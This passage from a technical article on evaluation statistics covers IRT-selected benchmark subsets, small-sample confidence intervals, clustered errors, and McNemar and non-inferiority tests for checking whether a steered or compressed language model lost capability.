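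Scores from half the MMLU items were still far from the full-benchmark scores. When the IRT model described items by difficulty alone, the selected half was too hard, and scores were 6.5 points too low on average. When the IRT model also included discrimination, scores were 8 points too high. On models not used in the fitting, the overestimate grew to 10 points, and to 18 with a third parameter for lucky guesses. These are average errors in one direction over dozens of question sets, so a single unlucky draw can't explain them.

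These were plain averages of the selected items, with no weights or IRT correction. The figures show how large the bias can get when a team selects items with IRT and then averages the answers as if the items were a random sample. Because the averages were uncorrected, the figures don't describe gp-IRT. They also don't apply to anchor items, which are chosen by a procedure that aims for representativeness.

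The same study suggests that a subset whose scores are six points too low can still rank models very well. Selecting MMLU items by IRT difficulty alone preserved the order of unfamiliar models almost perfectly, with a typical rank correlation of 1.00 (1 means an identical order), against about 0.70 for random halves. Adding discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.83, and adding guessing lowered it to 0.69. Dhar and colleagues note that selecting items by average pass rate, without IRT, preserved rankings about equally well when they carried a selection from one language to another.

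### Where selection earns its keep

The case for IRT subsets is strongest when many calibration models are available and the new model resembles them. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, a team from Cohere and the University of Bristol calibrated each method on 30 models spanning the full range of scores on a public leaderboard, and ran 10% of the items in seven benchmarks. The average error, weighted across benchmarks, was 2.80 points for random items and 1.85 for gp-IRT. A plain random average would need a little over twice as many items to match gp-IRT's error.

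This agrees well with the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which gp-IRT cut the error by about a third at 100 items. The contrast with the 70-benchmark study is probably due largely to the use of 30 calibration models instead of five. Ling and colleagues themselves found that fitted methods improved as they added calibration models, although BestRand remained comparable to the best fitted methods even with hundreds of calibration models.

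Better regression can improve on gp-IRT. The Cohere and Bristol team chose items whose results track the overall score without duplicating each other. Their regression weighted pairs of items as well as single items, so passing two particular items together could count for more than passing each separately. This method lowered the error to 1.54 points. The same kind of regression also improved predictions from subsets chosen by gp-IRT and clustering.

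The advantage in ranking was smaller. Random items misordered about 11.5% of model pairs, compared with 10.2% for gp-IRT and 8.2% for the new method. When the team calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%, the gains disappeared, as they had for Zhang and colleagues. The error was then 3.12 points for random items, 3.67 for gp-IRT and 10.54 for the new method.

For an ordinary model within the calibration range, a team that uses tinyMMLU with its proper scoring can therefore expect 100 items to give roughly the precision of 200 to 250 random items. Running fewer items saves substantial work if each one is a long agent task. For multiple-choice questions, running 250 random items is often practical, and the result doesn't depend on the model resembling earlier ones.

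### Models altered by steering or fine-tuning

A steered model may be no stronger than the calibration models and still differ from all of them in which questions it fails. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of difference directly. They took the share of items on which two models both pass or both fail, and compared it with the share to expect if the two models' failures were unrelated:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

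Two models that each pass 70% of items would agree on 58% of them by chance, because both pass 49% and both fail 9%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.5. Averaging a new model's similarity over all the calibration models gives a single figure for that model.

Every method except the plain random average tended to make larger errors on new models that were less similar to the calibration models. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, a prediction method with 50 items was more accurate overall than the random average with 100 items, but less accurate on the least similar models. A method with a low average error can therefore still be inaccurate for unusual models.

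How much this matters depends on the kind of difference. The Cohere and Bristol team tested methods on whole held-out model families, such as Qwen or Llama. The error of gp-IRT rose from 1.83 to 2.08 points, still below the 2.68 for random items. Maia Polo and colleagues got similarly reassuring results on fine-tuned models, which is direct evidence for using IRT subsets after ordinary fine-tuning.

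A change in level seems harder to handle. When Ling and colleagues calibrated tinyBenchmarks on higher-scoring models and tested it on low-scoring ones, its error at 20% of items was 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 for random sampling. That was the widest gap among the five kinds of mismatch they tried, though the fitted methods probably again had too few calibration models. The best regression in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* tended to overestimate the weakest models' scores, and the team advises against using its subsets for models much weaker or stronger than the calibration set. Steering that badly damages a good model turns it into a weak one, and its MMLU score could even fall below the 30% cut-off for the tinyBenchmarks calibration set.

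These measurements all come from models that differ in strength, family or specialisation. Applying them to steering takes some inference, and the conclusion depends on how strongly the steering vector acts. Light steering leaves most answers unchanged, so the steered model is about as similar to the calibration models as the original was, and the subset should work about equally well for both.

Strong steering could produce failures that no calibration model had. Suppose a refusal vector makes a model decline every question about viruses and poisons, including 500 that it used to get right on a benchmark of 14,000. Its full-benchmark score falls by 3.6 points. tinyBenchmarks clusters questions by which ordinary models passed them, so an easy question about viruses may share a cluster with easy questions about history. If the anchor, the question that represents the cluster, is about history,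 the new refusals in that cluster don't affect the estimated score. If the anchor is about viruses, one refusal counts as failing the whole cluster, including the history questions. The measured loss could easily be one point or seven instead of 3.6.

Refusals also distort the p-IRT part of the score. They lower the model's estimated ability, so p-IRT predicts more failures on all the items that draw on that ability, including ones the model would still answer correctly. Maia Polo and colleagues' warning about models that fail simple questions but pass complicated ones applies here, because a refusal has little to do with how hard the question is.

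A random subset could also contain too few or too many questions about viruses, but its errors would average out over repeated draws, and their typical size is easy to calculate. Everyone who uses a fixed set of anchors gets the same error for the same kind of damage. This error doesn't cancel in a before-and-after comparison, because it affects only the steered version.

A team can check for the problem by running a few strongly steered versions on the full benchmark and comparing the results with the subset scores. Vu and Nguyen could have run three versions on all of MMLU with 42,000 answers, about a third as many as they collected.

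## Confidence intervals for a score from a hundred questions

A team that draws its 100 items at random can work out the typical error of its score without running the rest of the benchmark. Suppose the model would pass a share p of all the items. A randomly chosen item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average score is p, and its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

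$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

With n independent draws, the variances add up to np(1 − p). The pass rate is the total divided by n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n², and the square root of that is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The team doesn't know p, so it uses the observed pass rate instead. For 60 right answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 points. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model that gets 60% right:

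| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 | 42.5% to 77.5% | 17.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 9.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 55.7% to 64.3% | 4.3 |
| 14,000 | 0.4 | 59.2% to 60.8% | 0.8 |

A score of 60% on 100 items is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about half to nearly 70% of the benchmark. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items. The score affects the width less. With 100 items, the half-width of the 95% interval is 9.8 points at a score of 50% and 5.9 points at 90%.

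The formula is for items scored 1 or 0. With partial credit, the team should replace p(1 − p) with the actual variance of the item scores. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the p(1 − p) formula throughout, which tends to make intervals for partial-credit scores too wide.

### Where the usual interval fails

The usual interval is reliable only if there are enough items for the bell curve to be a good approximation and the observed pass rate is close enough to the true rate to give a sensible standard error. Both conditions fail when the set is small or the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 100 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A model with a true pass rate of 98% will pass all 100 items in 13% of random draws, and the interval will then miss the true rate. Over all draws, the nominal 95%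 interval contains this model's true rate only about 87% of the time, compared with close to 95% for a model with a true rate of 60%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then measured the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5% at 100 items, and its coverage was worse with fewer items.

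That 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and at 100 items most of the shortfall must come from true rates near 0% or 100%. For sets of fewer than 50 items, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found coverage of around 92.5% even when the true rate was between 50% and 70%.

Some teams instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times and records how much the average varies. It has the same weakness, since resampling 100 right answers always gives 100 right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that it was also unreliable on small sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

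### Three better intervals for 98 out of 100

If a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, the usual standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, even though a refusal rate can't exceed 100%.

The *Wilson interval* corrects this by calculating the standard error at each candidate true rate instead of at the observed one. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. A true rate of 93%, for instance, has a standard error of 2.55 points, so a score of 98% is about 1.96 standard errors away and 93% just makes it into the interval. The usual method excludes 93% because it applies the smaller standard error for 98%. Solving for the two ends gives

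$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96.

The *exact interval*, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve approximation. For a score of 98 out of 100, its lower end is the true pass rate at which a model would pass 98 or more items 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would pass 98 or fewer 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

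A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a judgement about which pass rates are plausible before seeing any answers. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 98 passes and 2 failures, the updated judgement is the Beta(99, 3) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Method | 95% interval for 98 of 100 |
|---|---|
| Usual (normal approximation) | 95.3% to 100.7% |
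| Wilson | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| Exact | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.0% to 99.4% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, and all allow for a model that complies with 7% of dangerous requests, whereas the usual interval stops at 4.7%. In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage even on small sets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

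For a score near the middle of the range on 100 items, the choice of method makes little difference. The Wilson interval for 60 of 100 runs from 50.2% to 69.1%, within about half a point at both ends of the usual interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Miller's advice to use the CLT therefore does little harm in a typical MMLU check, but it could mislead readers about a refusal rate of 98%.

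### Questions that share a passage or a template

All these intervals treat the items as independent draws. But reading-comprehension benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, and one misreading of the passage may cause a model to fail them all. If a model always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, ten questions on that passage would provide no more information than one.

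Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a correction from the social sciences:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here D_c is the number of right answers in cluster c minus the number expected from the overall pass rate. With an overall pass rate of 60%, a passage with ten right answers out of ten has a D_c of 4. If answers to questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, these differences are large, and so is the standard error. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

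Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP gives only about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions would.

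A simpler rule applies to clusters of equal size. If each source supplies V questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. With ten questions from each of ten templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points and the factor was 2.77, so the corrected standard error was 9.4 points. The actual spread was 9.2 points. As the questions came from fewer templates, the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, but its coverage fell from 99% to 54%.

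A team with only ten templates can't estimate ρ well from its own results, so that study takes it from an earlier pilot. Miller's formula is also a large-sample approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage too was too low on small sets, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster had the right coverage. That model had an advantage because the simulated data followed the cluster structure it assumes.

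Clustering matters most when a team takes its questions in blocks. A hundred questions drawn one by one from all of DROP would come mostly from different passages, and the ordinary formula would work for estimating the full-benchmark score. The first hundred questions in a file sorted by passage might cover only six passages, and the ordinary interval could then be about a third as wide as it should be.

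### Which score the interval is for

Statisticians disagree about how wide an interval should be when a team runs most or all of a benchmark. Miller treats the items as a sample from a super-population of questions, so some uncertainty remains even after the team has run every item. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the benchmark as a fixed, finite set. They argue that curated benchmarks often include adversarial and edge cases, and so need not represent any wider population of questions. On this view, the only randomness comes from which items the team draws, so no uncertainty remains once the team has run them all.

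Under the second view, the standard error needs a *finite-population correction*, the same factor that appears in the common-shift formula of Ling and colleagues:

$$SE_{\text{full benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses this correction and notes that it cuts the standard error by 5% when a team runs a tenth of the items, and by 29% when it runs half. For a benchmark of 200 items and a score of 60%, the half-widths in points are:

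| Items run | For the full-benchmark score | For all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 150 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 180 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 6.8 |

Both columns are correct, and which one a paper needs depends on its claim. A paper claiming "our subset reproduces the benchmark score" needs the first, while one claiming "steering left general ability intact" needs the second. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It uses the fixed set for reports on a published benchmark and the wider population for questions about how a training method affects reasoning in general.

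Using the wider interval for the narrower claim only understates the precision of the result, but the reverse mistake overstates the evidence. Readers have to watch for the reverse mistake because published error bars don't all cover the same sources of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists several benchmarks, including MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose intervals hold the items fixed and cover only the variation between repeated runs.

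For 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, the disagreement makes no practical difference. The correction reduces the half-width from 9.60 points to 9.57.

### Subsets chosen by IRT

None of these formulas applies directly to anchor items, because the formulas describe how a score varies over repeated random draws and anchors are not a random sample. A given model's error on a fixed set of anchors is much the same every time. The ordinary interval may be too wide, because good anchors represent the benchmark better than random items do, or too narrow, because it does not account for bias when the new model differs from the calibration models.

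The most direct replacement is to measure the errors on held-out models, whose full-benchmark scores are known. On MMLU, gp-IRT's estimates were within four points of the full score for 98 of 99 held-out models, so an interval of plus or minus four points is reasonable for an ordinary model of that period. This is less than half as wide as the interval from 100 random items.

*Conformal prediction* makes this procedure precise, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses it to put 80% intervals around predicted benchmark scores. For a 95% interval, a team needs at least 19 held-out models and takes the largest of their errors as the half-width. A twentieth model of the same kind has only a one in twenty chance of a larger error. The requirement that the models be of the same kind is difficult for steering research, because errors on ordinary models may be a poor guide to errors on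 strongly steered ones. Vu and Nguyen could have picked 19 of their 216 steered versions at random and run them on all of MMLU, but this would have taken 266,000 answers, twice as many as they collected. With three versions, the largest error gives only a 75% interval.

A researcher can also calculate the interval from the uncertainty of the fitted ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a standard error with each ability estimate, calculated from the Fisher information of the items. The standard error gives an interval for the ability, and predicting the full-benchmark score at both ends of it gives an interval for the score. In the earlier example of 100 perfectly matched items, the standard error of the ability was 0.2, so the ability interval is plus or minus 0.39. If the rest of the benchmark is like those items, the predicted score runs from 40% to 60%, which is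 no narrower than the ordinary interval for 50 right answers out of 100. IRT can improve on the ordinary interval only when items differ and the fitted parameters describe those differences correctly.

This interval also assumes that the item parameters are known and the IRT model is correct. Mandujano Reyes allowed for some uncertainty in the parameters and checked the resulting pass probabilities against withheld answers. With only the abilities uncertain, the predictions were off by 5 to 7 points on average. When difficulty and discrimination were also uncertain, the average error rose to between 18 and 26 points, so the study kept discrimination fixed. The withheld answers came from the same 12 models used for fitting, so the check doesn't cover a new or altered model.

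Wu and colleagues offer a third approach, which keeps the predictions but restores random selection. A statistical model similar to IRT predicts the new model's chance of passing each item and favours the most useful items, but every item keeps some known chance of selection. Each draw then gives an estimate of the full-benchmark score:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{p}_j + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{z - \hat{p}}{q}$$

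The first term is the average prediction over all N items. In the second, z is the model's actual result on the chosen item, p̂ is the prediction for that item, and q is its chance of selection. Dividing by q gives more weight to items that the procedure rarely picks. The final score is the average of φ over all the draws. If every item has the same chance of selection, the second term is the actual result minus the prediction. So if the predictions average 64% but the actual results average 4 points lower than predicted, the estimate is 60%.

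Bad predictions therefore widen the interval without biasing the score, which is desirable for a steered model. Zhang and colleagues' comparison supports this approach, since the only method that still beat the plain average on stronger models also corrected its predictions with real answers.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on 2,200 leaderboard models newer than the ones they used for fitting. With complete past results, it was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. Coverage stayed near 95% regardless of how new or strong the model was. But the coverage guarantee holds only for large samples, and the smallest run on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, used about 300 questions. At that size, coverage was already too low by less than one point, and the tests don't show how the method performs with a hundred questions.

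## Comparing a model with its altered version, and showing that nothing got worse

The intervals so far describe a single score, but a claim that a model kept its capabilities depends on comparing two. In the opening case, a model got 66 of 100 items right before an alteration and 65 after it. If the two versions had answered separate random sets of questions, each score would have a standard error of about 4.7 points. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference would be 6.7 points.

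The two versions answered the same questions, though, so the shift common to both largely cancels in the difference between their scores. It does not fully cancel if the alteration hurts performance on a kind of question that the subset over- or under-represents, as with the refusals about viruses.

### Only the changed answers count

To benefit from this, the team has to compare the answers item by item. It gives an item a 1 if the model passed it before the alteration and failed it afterwards, a −1 for the reverse, and a 0 if the result stayed the same. The items with a 1 or a −1 are *discordant items*, and the average over all items is the net loss, Δ. Squaring turns every discordant item into a 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the average square is the share of discordant items, d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the standard error of the net loss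 is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

A drop from 66 to 65 can come about in many ways:

| Items lost | Items gained | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | −3.4 to 5.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.3 | −5.5 to 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 5.6 | −9.9 to 11.9 |

Every row has the same two published percentages, so a reader can't work out the interval from them alone. A paper also has to report either the number of discordant items or Miller's equivalent, the correlation between the two sets of item scores.

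The best measurements of d come from compressed models. Quantization, the most common kind of compression, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared several models with their quantized versions on about 20,000 to 25,000 items. Most quantized versions differed from the original on 3% to 13% of items. Even an unchanged model, rerun on the same or different hardware and software, differed from its earlier run on 1.3% to 2.8% of items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public records and found a median d of 12% overall and 4.8% among the newer models.

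Unrelated models disagree on more items than a model and its mildly altered version do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's pass rate. For two models that each pass 65% of items, this implies that about 23% of items are discordant. The calculations below assume 10%, which seems reasonable for a mildly altered model, though strong steering could easily produce more.

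Items on which both versions agree don't help show which version is better, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found that the result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 items. The remaining items contained 86% to 89% of the discordant items in two later comparisons with quantized models. Dropping the stable items therefore reduces the computation needed to detect damage from quantization. It is riskier for steering, because a refusal vector could make the model fail an item whose result never changed in the random runs. The dropped items also still count toward the total when calculating the size of a loss, which is a share of all the items.

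### The exact test on 100 items

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of comparison in 1947. If the alteration caused no net change in ability, a discordant item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the flip of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often that many coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the observed losses and gains.

Suppose six of the 100 items are discordant and all six are losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, this would happen one time in 64. Counting the opposite result, six gains, doubles the probability to one in 32, so p = 0.031, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Five losses and no gains give p = 0.063, which is not. So on 100 items with one run of each version, no net change below 6 points can be significant under this test.

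Most alterations also produce some gains, which raises the bar:

| Discordant items | Least lopsided significant split | Net change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 | 0.043 |

Large damage still shows up clearly. If steering loses 18 items and gains 3, the score falls by 15 points and p is 0.0015.

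This limit affects published work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on sets of at most eight audio clips. In some sets, the judges disagreed on five clips, all five favoured the same judge, and the difference was still not significant on the exact test.

The exact test is somewhat too cautious, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With it, five losses and no gains give p = 0.031, so the smallest detectable loss on 100 items falls from 6 points to 5. Kübler and colleagues get the same limit with a one-sided test, which looks only for losses and is legitimate if the team chooses it before seeing the results. Neither test can detect a 2-point loss on 100 items.

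All these tests count every item equally. A team that uses anchor items can run the tests on the raw answers, but the result doesn't apply to a weighted score or a gp-IRT estimate.

### How large a loss the test can be expected to find

A true loss of 6 points won't reliably produce six lost items in a sample of 100. Even if the alteration causes no gains at all, it will produce six or more losses only 56% of the time. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. For a small change it is approximately

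$$\Delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

An observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of observed differences to pass that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 from zero. With 100 questions, 10% of them discordant, that is 8.9 points. The exact test does about as well here, with 82% power to detect a 9-point loss.

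Solving the formula for n shows that detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,000 questions. The table gives the minimum detectable difference in points for other cases.

| Items | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 14,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

One cell is empty because the net loss can't exceed the share of discordant items. If 5% of items are discordant and every one is a loss, a test with 100 questions will detect the damage only 38% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes the same problem in a comparison on 60 tasks. A method that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would have produced a significant result about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have required 157 tasks.

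The share of discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, matters as much as the number of items. In one comparison in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 35 of 200 items (17.5%) were discordant, so the minimum detectable difference was 8.3 points. In other comparisons on the same benchmark, 2.5% to 7.5% of items were discordant, so the minimum was between 3.1 and 5.4 points. A 3-point gain in one of those comparisons is better evidence than a 3.5-point gain in the first.

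In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked the formula on real data by repeatedly drawing samples of the size it recommends from leaderboard results. The test detected the known gaps in 80% to 83% of the samples. Kotawala also examined 40 comparisons between models on four full benchmarks. The benchmarks could detect all 23 gaps above 5 points with 80% power, but none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less.

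The formula assumes that losses on different items are independent. Kotawala found one pair of models whose 6.6-point gap on MMLU-Pro came mostly from particular subjects. Treating the subjects as clusters raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. The correction is this large because it applies to samples with hundreds of questions per subject. With 100 questions over the same 14 subjects, about seven each, it would widen the standard error by only about 10%. Steering that harms performance in one subject would cause the same problem, so a team running thousands of items should check the losses by subject.

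### An older problem in language research

Researchers had worked out most of this before steering papers existed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) studied claims of improvement on GLUE, then a leading set of language tests. The paper estimated how often two models would agree on an item, then used McNemar's test to find the minimum detectable difference for each test set.

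On the three smallest sets, the average reported gain was too small to detect. On WNLI, which had 147 items, a gain over the best model had to be at least 5.3 points to be detectable, but the average was 1.7. The average gain was large enough to detect on the larger sets. On QNLI, which had 5,463 items, the minimum was 0.6 points and the average gain was 1.3. Overall, Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of the reported improvements.

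They also warned that small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect. On 100 items with 10% discordant, the exact test detects a true 2-point loss only about one time in twenty. When it does, the observed change is at least 6 points, three times the true loss. If teams report only significant results, readers will think that steering rarely causes damage and that the damage is severe, even though small losses may be common.

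### Ruling out a loss

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equally good, and with 100 items it will seldom reject that assumption if the altered version is only a few points worse. Medical researchers often used to treat a non-significant result as proof of equality. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a non-significant result, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance.

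A *non-inferiority test* reverses the starting assumption. The team first chooses the largest loss it would accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*, M. The test then assumes that the true loss is at least M, and the team may claim that nothing got meaningfully worse only if the data reject this. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual procedure, which is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the loss and check that it stays below the margin. The upper end of that interval is

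$$\text{upper limit} = \Delta + 1.645 \times SE$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only the upper end matters, and the true loss lies above it in 5% of repetitions.

In the opening case, suppose the model lost six items and gained five. The upper limit on the loss is then 1 + 1.645 × 3.3, or 6.5 points. A team that had set a margin of 7 points could claim non-inferiority, but with a margin of 2 points its result would be inconclusive. If the model had lost five and gained five, its observed score would not have changed, but the upper limit would still be 5.2 points. A typical check on 100 items can therefore rule out only losses above about 5 points.

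The number of items needed to rule out a loss of M with 80% power, if the alteration truly does no harm, is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\, d}{M^2}$$

For a 2-point margin and 10% discordant items, this comes to about 1,550 items. About 680 would be enough if the observed change were exactly zero, but an unharmed model will appear to have gotten worse half the time. If steering truly lowers the score by 1 point, the test has to distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss, which takes about 6,200 items.

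As with a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero if none of the 100 results change. But if an alteration breaks 3% of all items, a random sample of 100 will include none of the broken ones about 5% of the time. A perfect match on 100 items therefore cannot rule out a loss of nearly 3 points. Ruling out a 2-point loss by the same standard takes at least 149 items with no losses.

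Singh used the discordant shares in the 1,707 comparisons to calculate how many items individual benchmarks need. With a 2-point margin, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, typically needed 749 items, and MMLU needed 2,164. GPQA needed fewer because compression changed fewer of its answers, even though it is the harder test. Singh presents these numbers as enough to show equivalence, meaning that the score moved by less than 2 points in either direction. They give 80% power to rule out a loss that large, but only about 60% to rule out both a loss and a gain.

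Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a margin set in advance. But of the 11 that gave enough information to assess, 10 were based on enough items to test against a 2-point margin at typical discordance. A steering team with 100 items does not have enough data for that test.

### Who chooses the margin

The result depends on the margin M, so a team could pass the test by choosing a large one. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points. With 900 paired items per model, four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, yet all four counted as equivalent because the gaps were at most 4.8 points. Both findings can be true, because a precise measurement can show that a loss is real and smaller than the margin. But many users would care about a loss of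 4.8 points in general ability.

A margin is most convincing if the team sets it before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of edits to the activations of models that use software tools, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed. The paper labels the analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had established that 7 points is negligible in practice.

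*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data would support. For a capability check, this is the upper limit on the loss. "We can rule out losses above 5.2 points" lets readers apply their own standard and is much more informative than "we found no significant loss".

### Pooling several benchmarks

Steering papers often test several benchmarks, so the 100 items used in these calculations can understate their total sample. If 10% of items are discordant, pooling five subsets of 100 items lowers the minimum detectable difference from 8.9 points to 4.0. If the pooled score doesn't change, the upper limit on the loss falls from 5.2 points to 2.3. That is low enough to rule out a moderate loss shared by all five benchmarks, but too high for a 2-point margin.

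However, the pooled result describes only the average over the five benchmarks. Suppose steering lowers the mathematics score by 10 points, without turning any wrong answers there into right ones, and causes equal losses and gains on the other four benchmarks. The pooled loss is 2 points, and the pooled test detects it less than 30% of the time. A test on the 100 mathematics items alone would detect the mathematics loss 94% of the time, or 79% after a correction for running five tests.

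When scores are pooled, gains on one benchmark can also hide losses on another. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with many of its weights removed. Its pooled score fell by 2.6 points, but its score on hard mathematics fell by 6.3, while its score on a set of multi-step reasoning problems rose by 8.1.

Kübler and colleagues therefore run two further tests beside the pooled one. The first checks whether the most significant loss on any single benchmark is more extreme than chance would explain, given the number of benchmarks. The second, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks. For one 8-bit version of Llama, the pooled loss was 0.1 points and far from significant. But on GPQA the model got 17 items wrong that the original had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong, and both of the other tests were significant. Flagging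 a model when any of the three tests is significant could raise the false positive rate from 5% to as much as 15%, although in simulations it was usually lower.

Ruling out damage on all five benchmarks takes more data than these tests for damage do, because the model must pass a separate non-inferiority test on each benchmark. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an unharmed model will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% with a 2-point margin would take about 2,800 items per benchmark.

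## Noise from repeated runs, seeds, prompts and judges

When Kübler and colleagues ran one unaltered model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, the result changed at least once on 53% of the items. A before-and-after comparison with one run of each version therefore mixes the effect of the alteration with changes that would have happened anyway. Training runs, the prompts used to build a steering vector and the choice of judge add more variation, and adding benchmark questions doesn't always reduce it.

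### Two parts of one variance

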